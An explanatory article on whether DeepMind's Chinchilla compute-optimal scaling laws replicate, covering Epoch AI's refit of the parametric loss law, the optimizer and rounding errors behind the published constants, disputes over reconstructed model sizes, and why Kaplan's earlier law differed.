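# Do the Chinchilla scaling laws replicate? Epoch AI's re-analysis of DeepMind's compute-optimal training result

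## What did the Chinchilla paper claim, and how did it reach its numbers?

The Chinchilla scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a large language model's performance to its size and the amount of text it is trained on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues introduced them in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and they are named after Chinchilla, a model that the AI company DeepMind trained that year. Developers have since relied on them to decide how to spend a training budget. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI refitted one of the formulas and got different numbers, which raised doubts about the reliability of the original result.

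A language model predicts text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. It computes its predictions from its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training changes these numbers step by step so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss (L) is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions. The large models of 2022 reached a loss of roughly 2, which means they typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%.

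Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). For every token the model reads, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, adds about four more operations per parameter. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also counted the operations in more detail and got results within 10% of this approximation for the model sizes they compared.

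Because C depends on the product of N and D, a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the size of the model has to halve the amount of training text. A model that is too large for its budget is trained on too little text to make good use of its parameters, while one that is too small has too few parameters to take full advantage of the text. The compute-optimal pair, the N and D that give the lowest loss for that budget, lies between these extremes. Developers can usually afford only one training run at the largest scale, so they have to predict the pair from smaller runs.

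### The claim and its test

In early 2022, most of the largest models had been trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on that amount. This practice followed an earlier scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, under which model size should grow much faster than data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters (N) and training tokens (D) should grow at equal rates, so a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double its training data.

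The paper's projections imply about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters needs 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion needs 205 billion, and one with a trillion needs 21.2 trillion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "20-to-1" heuristic, and most people know the result in this form. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer over-training, which means training a smaller model on more text, because the smaller model costs less to run.

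Hoffmann and colleagues tested the claim by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It beat Gopher on almost every evaluation. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% of questions correctly against Gopher's 60.0%. On 62 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four.

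This comparison is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but weaker evidence for the ratio of 20, because it includes only two large runs, with none in between. Unlike Gopher, Chinchilla also used a newer training algorithm (AdamW instead of Adam) and kept a higher-precision copy of its parameters, and these changes improved the loss in the team's own small-scale checks. A precise estimate of the ratio has to come from the fits.

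### Three estimates of the same split

The paper estimates the best split in three ways. Each yields two allocation exponents, a and b: with compute C, the optimal N grows as C^a and the optimal D as C^b. Since C is proportional to N times D, a and b must add up to 1. If both are 0.5, the optimal model for 100 times as much compute is ten times as large and is trained on ten times as much text.

Approach 1 uses training curves from models of fixed sizes. The team trained models ranging from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, running each size four times with training lengths that varied by a factor of 16. Each size needed several runs because the learning rate, the size of the training steps, falls over the course of a run. Partway through a long run it is still high, so the loss at that point is worse than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. The team smoothed the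 curves, found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, and fitted a power law to those runs.

Approach 2 fixes the compute instead. For each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the team trained models of different sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. Plotting final loss against model size for one budget gives a U-shaped IsoFLOP curve, with the best size at the bottom. The team fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point, and fitted a power law to the nine results. The method needs only simple curve fitting, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among its later users. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other datasets and found a = 0.50 for web text and a = 0.53 for code.

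Approach 3 pools the final losses from both sets of experiments and fits a single formula to them, the parametric loss law. The paper's results, with the optimum that Hoffmann and colleagues projected for Gopher's budget, were these:

| | a (80% interval) | b (80% interval) | Optimal N | Optimal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 | 0.50 (0.488–0.502) | 0.50 (0.501–0.512) | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
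| Approach 2 | 0.49 (0.462–0.534) | 0.51 (0.483–0.529) | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Approach 3 | 0.46 (0.454–0.455) | 0.54 (0.542–0.543) | 40 billion | about 2.4 trillion |

The last figure for D follows from C = 6ND. The team bootstrapped the intervals by refitting each estimate to 100 random samples of 80% of the data and recording the 10th and 90th percentiles. All three projections extrapolate far beyond the experiments, since Gopher's compute budget is almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets in Approach 2.

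### The parametric loss law and its optimum

The law has three terms:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data because even an ideal predictor would often be unsure of the next word. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, since a transformer (the standard network design for language models) with N parameters does worse than the ideal predictor even when perfectly trained. The third is the penalty for finite training, since the model takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly the penalties shrink.

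To find the five constants, the team minimised the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so outliers count for less. The threshold was very low, with errors above about 0.1% treated as large. The team used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that moves downhill from a starting point until it meets a stopping criterion. Such a search can get stuck in a local minimum, so the team started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations of values and kept the best result. The published fit, rounded as in the paper, is E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the model size reduces the second term by about 21%, and doubling the data reduces the third by about 18%.

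The best split of a budget follows by calculus. Putting D = C/(6N) into the law leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N and rearranging gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is the rate at which loss falls per proportional increase in parameters, and the right side is the same rate for tokens. At the optimum, then, 1% more parameters and 1% more text buy the same improvement. Replacing D by C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives

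N_opt = G(C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G)(C/6)^b,

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β).

The exponent a, which sets how fast the optimal model size grows with compute, has the data exponent β in its numerator. If β is smaller than α, as in the published fit, the data penalty shrinks more slowly than the size penalty, so training tokens should grow faster than parameters as compute increases. The ratio of optimal tokens to optimal parameters grows as C^(b−a). A constant ratio such as 20 is therefore strictly optimal only when α and β are equal.

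Rounding matters in this calculation. The paper's source files give more precise values in comments, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reproduces them: E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. With these values, G is about 1.30 and a is 0.456. At Gopher's budget, N_opt is then 40 billion parameters and D_opt is 2.4 trillion tokens, or about 59 tokens per parameter.

### A disagreement already visible in 2022

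Fifty-nine is a long way from 20. The exponents look close in the table, but a small difference in an exponent compounds over many orders of magnitude. The paper's appendix lists how much text each approach calls for at a given model size, and dividing gives the tokens per parameter:

| Model size | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
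| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the published fit implies a ratio of roughly 70 training tokens per parameter. Sampling error, as the Chinchilla paper reported it, cannot explain the gap between Approach 3 and the other two approaches, because Approach 3's interval for a lies entirely below theirs. That interval is also oddly narrow, at 0.001 wide compared with 0.072 for Approach 2, and it excludes the paper's own estimate of 0.46. It is also inconsistent with the reported interval of 0.542–0.543 for b, because the two exponents add up to 1, so a range of 0.454–0.455 for a would require 0.545–0.546 for b.

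Hoffmann and colleagues described the three sets of predictions as comparable, but noted that Approach 3 predicts smaller optimal models at large budgets. They gave two reasons. First, the formula fitted runs below about 10^21 FLOP less well than larger ones, and the Huber loss treated the poorly fitting points as outliers, so the larger runs dominated the fit. Second, the line of optimal model size against compute should be straight on logarithmic axes, but they saw it flatten slightly as compute grew. A fit dominated by the larger runs therefore has a lower slope, and predicts a smaller model when extended to Gopher's budget.

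If this explanation is right, Approach 3 might even have been the better guide to very large compute budgets, and the authors warned that they might still be overestimating the optimal size of large models. They also had some support for their weighting, because a higher threshold in the Huber loss made the formula worse at predicting larger runs held out of the fit. But the explanation assumes that the optimiser had found the best values for the formula, and the paper includes no separate check of that.

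The Chinchilla team estimated that the optimal model for Gopher's compute budget had between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and chose the upper end, citing the supply of data and computational efficiency. They trained no 40-billion-parameter model for comparison, so Chinchilla's result could not establish where in that range the optimum lay. The published fit suggests that the comparison would have been uninformative anyway. It predicts a loss of 1.967 for Gopher, 1.921 for Chinchilla and 1.918 for the optimal model size, so moving from Gopher to Chinchilla captures nearly all of the available gain.

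The disagreement might seem unimportant to a developer who only wants to train one compute-optimal model, but Approach 3 has other uses. Its parametric law predicts a loss for any N and D, whereas Approaches 1 and 2 only find the best N and D for each budget. Besiroglu and colleagues consider Approach 3 the most useful of the three for that reason. Within weeks of the paper, DeepMind's *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022) compared Chinchilla with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and 768 billion training tokens. PaLM was far too large for its budget by Chinchilla standards, but Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues predicted that such a model, trained on DeepMind's data, would still beat Chinchilla because it had about five times the compute. The published fit also gives such a model a loss of 1.905, lower than Chinchilla's.

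Over-training poses the same kind of problem, because the developer deliberately departs from the optimum and needs to know how much that raises the loss. Czech and colleagues report that Approach 3 and its variants are much more common in that setting, and they list many later laws that add terms to the formula to account for repeated data, lower numerical precision or sparse networks. Besiroglu and colleagues name studies that also reused the fitted constants, to balance training costs against the cost of serving users and to weigh a model's loss against its carbon footprint. An error in those constants would carry over into all such calculations, even if the 20-to-1 rule were sound.

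## What did Epoch AI find when it fitted the law again?

Refitting the parametric loss law requires the model size, number of training tokens and final loss of each run. Hoffmann and colleagues had published these only as coloured dots in a figure, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the numbers from the figure. Because they trained no models of their own, their work can show whether DeepMind fitted its formula properly, but not whether new experiments would give the same result.

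### Rebuilding the data from a figure

The figure has training compute on the horizontal axis and model size on the vertical axis, and the colour of each dot shows the loss. The team converted the paper's PDF to SVG, a format that stores every shape as text, with its coordinates and colour. They found the dots in this text and extracted the position and colour of each one. They used the axis labels to convert positions into FLOP and parameters, and the number of tokens follows from C ≈ 6ND.

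Loss was harder to recover because the figure shows it only by colour, in 256 shades spaced logarithmically from 2.00 to 5.00. The team worked out which loss each shade stood for and matched every dot to a shade, which gives a precision of about 0.01. Neighbouring shades are about 0.36% apart, so rounding to the nearest one can cause an error of up to 0.18%. That is coarse for this purpose, since the Huber loss in DeepMind's method treats errors above about 0.1% as large. But the rounding errors should fall in both directions, so they mostly add noise to the fit rather than bias it.

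An error in model size would be more serious, because it would shift many dots in the same direction. The vertical axis has no tick marks, so the team assumed that the middle of each label was level with its value.

The figure yielded 245 of DeepMind's more than 400 training runs. Near 10^19 FLOP, several of the larger models had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. The five most extreme had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, which at that budget means at least 2 billion parameters trained on at most about 800 million tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain the high losses, and the formula fits these runs badly, so they left the five out of their main fit and used the other 240.

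### The revised fit

The team followed DeepMind's procedure, minimising the same Huber loss on the logarithms of the losses, with a threshold of 10^-3. Because the fit uses logarithms, a 1% error counts equally at a loss of 2 and a loss of 4. The optimiser adjusts log A, log B and log E, which keeps A, B and E positive. It started from the same grid of 4,500 combinations as DeepMind's, with α and β between 0 and 2, log A and log B between 0 and 25, and log E between −1 and 1. To get standard errors, the team refitted the formula to 4,000 bootstrap samples of 240 runs, each drawn with replacement.

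| | Published fit (unrounded) | Revised fit | Standard error of revised fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.018 |

The penalty for limited model size hardly changed. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it is about 0.36 in both fits. The main differences are that the revised fit has a higher irreducible loss and a penalty for limited data that falls faster as training tokens increase. With 10 billion tokens, these two changes cancel, and the irreducible loss plus the data penalty is about 2.275 in both fits. With a trillion tokens, which is beyond the range of the experiments, the sum is 1.90 in the revised fit and 1.85 in the published one. The two laws can therefore give similar predictions for much of the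 data but different predictions for large models.

Leaving out inconvenient data can distort a fit, so the team also fitted the law to all 245 runs. α stayed at about 0.35, but β rose to 0.45 and E to 1.89. B rose to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650. Including the five omitted runs moved the fit even further from DeepMind's values and made it much less certain.

Besiroglu and colleagues report that the fit with the outliers implies an optimum of 25.6 tokens per parameter, close to the usual 20, but they do not give the compute budget. Their printed constants give 25.6 only near 2 × 10^19 FLOP, and about 6 at Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The constants also imply that a is 0.567, not the printed 0.512. The main fit is therefore better evidence for a ratio near 20.

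### Could the difference be chance?

Two samples from the same experiments will give slightly different constants, so the team tested whether sampling error could explain the gap. If DeepMind's values were the best fit to its full dataset, and the 240 runs were a random sample of that dataset, then the revised values should differ from DeepMind's by about as much as the bootstrap fits differ from the revised values.

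The team also used the bootstrap fits to estimate a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how errors in the constants vary together. If Δ is the difference between the two sets of values for log A, log B, log E, α and β, then ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ measures its size relative to the expected error. Under the assumptions above, this quantity should follow a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. For the unrounded published values, the probability of a difference at least this large was below 10^-48. It was still below 10^-35 when the team included the five outliers in estimating Σ.

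The exact values of probabilities this small are unreliable, because 4,000 bootstrap samples are too few to estimate the chance of such extreme events well. The test also assumes that the runs in the figure are typical of all the runs, which nobody outside DeepMind could check. Still, the difference is far too large to be ordinary sampling error.

When the constants are tested one at a time, only E (p = 2.6 × 10^-6) and β (p = 1.1 × 10^-4) differ significantly from DeepMind's values, each by about four standard errors. The differences in A, B and α are not significant, even though the revised B is five times the published one. The joint test gives a much smaller p-value than any of the separate tests because the constants can compensate for one another. For example, a wide range of values for B fits the data, but only in combination with suitable values of β and E. DeepMind's combination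 is inconsistent with the reconstructed data.

In a second test, the team compared how well the two sets of constants fit the data. They turned the Huber loss into a probability distribution, so that a better fit has a higher log-likelihood. On the 240 runs, the log-likelihood was 879.8 for the revised fit and 837.8 for the unrounded published fit. The revised constants were bound to fit somewhat better, because the team had chosen them to fit these runs. But a likelihood ratio test, which allows for the five adjustable constants, puts the probability of a gap this large at about 10^-16. The gap was about the same with the outliers included.

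### An interval that would need half a million runs

DeepMind's 80% interval for the allocation exponent a was 0.001 wide. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.018 for a. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so theirs is 2 × 1.28 × 0.018 ≈ 0.046 wide, about 46 times as wide as DeepMind's.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval 46 times narrower would require 46² = 2,116 times as many runs, or 240 × 2,116 ≈ 508,000. The paper shows the same multiplication but gives the result as 600,000, the figure you get by rounding 46 up to 50. DeepMind probably had between 400 and 500 runs.

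Rounding does not explain why DeepMind's interval is so narrow. The paper gives the interval's ends to three decimal places, so the true width could have been almost 0.002, but even that would take more than 120,000 runs. Unlike Epoch AI's bootstrap, DeepMind's refitted the law to samples of 80% of the data. If the team drew these samples without replacement, the samples would have overlapped heavily, and the interval would have come out about half as wide as it should. That would still leave most of the 46-fold gap unexplained. DeepMind's optimiser had in fact stopped too early, in both the main fit and the bootstrap fits.

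Epoch AI's wider interval, about 0.49 to 0.54, overlaps with the intervals DeepMind reported for Approaches 1 and 2. DeepMind's published Approach 3 value of 0.456 is about three standard errors below Epoch AI's revised estimate.

### The optimal model for Gopher's budget

For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. With the revised constants, G is about 0.12 and a is 0.5126, so

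N_opt = G(C/6)^a ≈ 72 billion parameters

D_opt = 9.6 × 10^22 / N_opt ≈ 1.33 trillion tokens

The revised law's optimum is about 18 tokens per parameter, whereas the unrounded published fit gave 40 billion parameters and 59 tokens per parameter. The revised optimum almost exactly matches the model size and amount of training data DeepMind chose for Chinchilla, and it is close to the estimates from Approaches 1 and 2.

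Besiroglu and colleagues named no budget for their own figure of roughly 70 for the published fit. It is compatible with 59, because the ratio depends on the budget:

| Training compute | Published fit (unrounded) | Revised fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 34 tokens per parameter | 22 tokens per parameter |
| 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP | 59 | 18 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 93 | 16 |

In the published fit, the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters reaches 70 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times Gopher's budget. In the revised fit, α and β are nearly equal, so the ratio falls only slightly as compute grows. This fall is not reliable, because a = 0.5, which would keep the ratio constant, is within one standard error of the estimate.

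The agreement with Approaches 1 and 2 supports the revised fit but doesn't independently confirm it, because all three estimates use training runs from the same DeepMind experiments. A peculiarity of DeepMind's data or training setup could affect them all. The agreement still removes the main reason to think that the formula itself gave a different answer from the other two methods.

### The dispute over model sizes

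Soon after the paper appeared, *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (Derek Jones, 2024) extracted the dots again, this time directly from the PDF's drawing instructions. The compute values matched Epoch AI's to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10%.

The disagreement came from the vertical axis, which had no tick marks. Two known positions on a logarithmic axis determine the whole scale. Jones used the top edge of the plot, at 100 billion parameters, and a dashed line that seemed to mark 40 billion. Epoch AI's label positions did not fit that scale, and Jones concluded that the team had misread the axis because it misjudged the height of the printed characters.

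Besiroglu replied that the dashed line was probably at 39.5 or 39.6 billion parameters, judging from the published values for Gopher's budget. Jones then checked the other half of the figure, where model size is on the horizontal axis, and put the line at 39.554 billion. Placing the line at 40 billion is off by only about 1%, but it stretches the scale, so the error grows to about 10% for the smallest models.

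This result favours Epoch AI's original reading. The spacing between its labels for 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters also puts the dashed line at 39.55 billion, so the 10% gap seems to have come from treating the line as exactly 40 billion. Jones's post nevertheless calls the alternative sizes corrected, and gives a bootstrap fit to them with α = 0.33, β = 0.37 and E = 1.80. Whichever reading is right, β and E, the two constants on which Epoch AI and DeepMind differ significantly, hardly change.

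DeepMind's model sizes are uncertain by a similar amount. Schaeffer and colleagues recalculated the sizes of the 50 models in the Chinchilla paper from their listed dimensions, such as the number and width of their layers. For every model, a standard formula gave a different size from the printed one, with an average difference of 7.4% and a maximum of 15.2%. They ran Epoch AI's fitting code with the printed sizes and with two recalculated versions. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the optimal ratio stayed near 20.

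They also changed the model sizes to see how much error the result could tolerate. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed A but had almost no effect on the exponents. Errors that made small models look larger and large models look smaller, or the reverse, affected the result more because they changed α and made the optimal ratio rise or fall with compute. Jones's alternative scale distorts the sizes slightly in this way. It should raise α by about 1%, much less than α's standard error of about 6%.

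### How loosely the data fix A and B

Jones's two fits to the same alternative model sizes give very different values of A. The direct fit gives 549, compared with 514 for Epoch AI's sizes, and the bootstrap fit gives 370, compared with 482. Changing the sizes raises A in one calculation and lowers it in the other, which suggests that most of the change in A comes from the fitting procedure and not from the model sizes.

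The constants A and B are also uncertain in the revised fit, with standard errors equal to 26% and 62% of their estimates. This is because they describe the penalties for a model with one parameter and for training on one token, far outside any experiment. The runs used billions of tokens, so a small change in β requires a large change in B to offset it. At 10 billion tokens, raising β by 0.02, its standard error, divides the data penalty by about 1.6, and B must rise by nearly 60% to compensate. A published value of B is therefore of little use without the β from the same fit, and combining constants from different fits can give badly wrong predictions.

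Such trade-offs do little harm within the range of the experiments, but they matter for extrapolation. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied four datasets, including 123 of the runs that Epoch AI had extracted. They fitted the law to each dataset using a version of DeepMind's method with 3,125 starting points. They then searched for the constants that gave the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest compute in the data, while matching the data at least as well as that fit. For the Chinchilla runs, that is somewhat beyond Gopher's compute budget. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the two extremes by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

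Part of this range reflects poor optimisation. The misfit of the original solutions was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value, and a search that gets closer to the minimum leaves fewer alternatives. But Mlodozeniec and Frei constructed an artificial dataset of ten observations in which two fits, both within 1% of the minimum, implied compute needs that differed by a factor of 75. Epoch AI ran the optimiser to convergence, which prevents early stopping, but every search can still end in a local minimum well above the lowest possible misfit. Other constants may also match the data almost as well and predict something different at larger scales.

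## Was the fault in the data, the formula or the fitting?

Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, replied to Epoch AI on Twitter in April 2024 that the fault was in the fitting. He explained that DeepMind's code averaged the Huber loss over the training runs instead of summing it, which made the optimiser stop before it reached the best constants. Besiroglu and colleagues added this explanation to the next version of their paper.

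### How an average stopped the search

Taking a mean instead of a sum affects when an optimiser stops, even though the same constants minimise both. DeepMind used L-BFGS-B, a variant of L-BFGS that can keep variables within bounds, with the default tolerances. In SciPy, the usual Python library for this work, the defaults end the search when a step lowers the objective by less than about 2 × 10^-9, or when no component of the gradient exceeds 10^-5. For any objective below 1, these limits are fixed amounts, so they become relatively looser as the objective gets smaller.

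DeepMind's fit minimized the average penalty over 400 runs, which was very small. With the Huber threshold at 10^-3, a run whose loss the formula mispredicts by 1% adds a penalty of only about 10^-5. If 1% is a typical error, the average is also about 10^-5, and the search ends once a step improves it by less than 0.02%. Summing the penalties instead makes both the objective and its gradient 400 times as large, so with the same tolerances the search continues until a step improves the fit by less than 0.00006%.

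A search may still be far from the best constants when its improvements have slowed to 0.02%. Changes in B, β and E can offset one another, so the objective has a long, nearly flat valley, which an optimiser moves along in many small improvements.

The same fault explains the narrow confidence intervals. If the optimiser stops soon after it starts on each bootstrap sample, the constants barely change from their starting values, and every sample produces nearly the same estimates.

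One of the Epoch AI researchers reported that the team could reproduce DeepMind's law exactly by making the same mistake on the reconstructed data. This is also good evidence that the reconstruction is close to DeepMind's data, since repeating the mistake on very different data would probably have given different constants. The researcher added that the team could not be sure the two datasets matched exactly. In the first version of their paper, Besiroglu and colleagues had allowed that DeepMind might have plotted its results wrongly, in which case the reconstruction would match the figure but not the experiments. They had also considered whether DeepMind had fitted losses from partway through each run, which could have supplied the hundreds of thousands of observations that the narrow interval required. They thought this unlikely, since the Chinchilla paper describes a fit to final losses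 only.

Outsiders still cannot check where the fault lay. DeepMind does not appear to have published a formal correction, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) reports that it never released the raw data from its IsoFLOP runs. Bryant and Liu had to use the 245 reconstructed runs instead.

### What rounding added

Early stopping accounts for only part of the misfit that Epoch AI first reported. Rounding also contributed. The Chinchilla paper prints β as 0.28, but the fitted value was 0.2849. Because the formula raises D, the number of training tokens, to the power β, the rounded exponent makes the data penalty 13% larger at 10^11 tokens ((10^11)^0.0049 ≈ 1.13). For a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, the unrounded published fit and the revised fit both predict a loss of 2.63, while the rounded constants give 2.69, which is more than 2% higher.

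Besiroglu and colleagues compared all three sets of constants on the 240 runs. The last column applies each set to Gopher's compute budget:

| Constants | Log-likelihood | Optimal tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Published fit, rounded | 562 | 93 |
| Published fit, unrounded | 838 | 59 |
| Revised fit | 880 | 18 |

Anyone who copied the constants from DeepMind's paper copied two errors, one from stopping the fit early and one from rounding. Rounding caused most of the visible misfit, accounting for 276 of the 318 points of log-likelihood between the rounded and the revised constants. Early stopping accounts for the other 42, but it had more effect on the division of compute. It raised the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters from 18 to 59, and rounding then raised it to 93.

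### Two versions and a disputed title

The first version of Epoch AI's paper, dated 17 April 2024, tested only the rounded constants. The published law missed the reconstructed losses by 0.05 on average, the revised law did better on 90% of the runs, and the likelihood ratio test gave a p-value below 10^-135. The May version added the unrounded constants and Borgeaud's explanation. With the unrounded constants the p-value rises to about 10^-16, and Besiroglu and colleagues attribute most of the poor fit to rounding. They had overstated how badly DeepMind's law fitted the data, but even the unrounded constants were wrong. Epoch AI's revised constants stayed the same, as did its criticism of DeepMind's narrow confidence intervals and of the implied split between parameters and tokens.

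Some readers also objected to the title, *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, because it suggested to them that somebody had retrained the models and got a different result. The team had re-analysed a figure and ended up supporting DeepMind's main recommendation. One reader proposed "Reanalyzed" instead. An Epoch AI author answered that one of the three approaches did fail to replicate, because of a software bug. That is a fair description of Approach 3, where DeepMind's stated method did not give DeepMind's numbers, and the abstract makes clear that the paper concerns this approach. But a reader who saw only the title could easily have concluded that the 20-to-1 rule had failed. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, describes the work more neutrally, as a more precise fit to the same training runs.

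### Which errors in the data would matter?

Errors in the data would make the fitted constants wrong even if the optimiser worked perfectly. The model sizes are the obvious concern, since the printed sizes do not match the listed architectures. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of this mismatch disappears if the parameter-count formula includes five blocks of attention parameters per layer instead of the standard four. The formula then matches 44 of the 50 printed sizes, and the largest difference falls from 15.2% to 8.7%.

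With all three sets of model sizes, the optimum stays near 20 tokens per parameter but falls slightly as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by about 1.2 with the printed sizes, 1.0 with the five-block formula and 0.6 with the standard formula. The uncertainty is too large to tell these trends apart.

Adding a constant to every model size has a much larger effect. Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted between 4 million and 40 million parameters. Adding 40 million nearly doubles the smallest model, which has 42 million parameters, but increases a model with 16 billion by only 0.25%. The small models then look closer in size to the large ones, so loss seems to fall faster with size and the fitted α rises. Across these changes, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, while β stayed within its error bars. If β is about 0.37, the optimal number of tokens per parameter would roughly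 halve with each tenfold increase in compute when α is 0.20, and grow by more than a third when α is 0.48.

Random errors in the sizes mainly widened the confidence intervals, though large ones also pushed the optimal ratio upwards.

These tests used Epoch AI's code and reconstructed data, so they cannot detect a fault in the recorded losses or in the way DeepMind trained its models. Only new training runs can do that. The best such runs came from work on an older puzzle, which was partly explained by an error similar to the added constant.

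### Why Kaplan's law gave a different answer

Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 law put the allocation exponent a at 0.73. A developer following it with 100 times as much compute would make the model 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much text, instead of increasing both tenfold. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate had skewed this result, because Kaplan's team had not matched its decay to the length of each run.

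*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found a simpler cause. Kaplan's team did not count the embedding parameters, which form the table that turns each token into a list of numbers for the network to process. This table grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest of the network grows roughly with the cube of the width, so embeddings make up a large share of a small model and almost none of a large one. Pearce and Song estimate that the two parts are equal when each has about 10 million parameters. Kaplan's models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, so many were small enough for the omission to matter.

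To measure the effect, Pearce and Song used the parametric loss law to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range. They estimated the exponent as Kaplan's team had, excluding embedding parameters. The estimate was 0.78 with the revised constants, whose true exponent is 0.51, and 0.74 with the published constants, whose true exponent is 0.46. The second estimate is closer to Kaplan's 0.73, but this is weak evidence for the published constants, because Kaplan's team and DeepMind's also used different data, architectures and training schedules.

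Pearce and Song also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of a = 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. When they used the best learning rate for each model, changing the learning rate schedule only moved the exponent between 0.46 and 0.49. The models are very small, so the experiment is better evidence that leaving out embeddings raises the exponent than it is for the value of 0.5.

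In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues used roughly a thousand times as much compute. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on the web-page dataset RefinedWeb and on OpenWebText2, which resembles the data Kaplan's team used. They started from a close imitation of Kaplan's setup, changed one feature after another, and estimated the exponent each time from IsoFLOP curves. The study covers more than 900 training runs.

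| Setup | a, RefinedWeb | a, OpenWebText2 | Optimal N at Chinchilla's budget (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Learning rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion |
| Tuned training settings, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

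The last layer turns the network's output into probabilities for the next token. Kaplan's team left this layer out when counting compute, so their count was too low by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the whole optimal run for some small models, so these models needed extra text to finish it. That inflated the optimal amount of data at small budgets and made it seem to grow more slowly with compute than it does. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

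Matching the learning rate decay to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The team closed the rest of the gap by tuning the learning rate, the batch size (the number of tokens in each training step) and a smoothing setting of the AdamW algorithm. Kaplan's fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens had left the smallest models with only a few hundred steps. The final setup kept the learning rate constant after warmup, so the Chinchilla exponent does not depend on decay.

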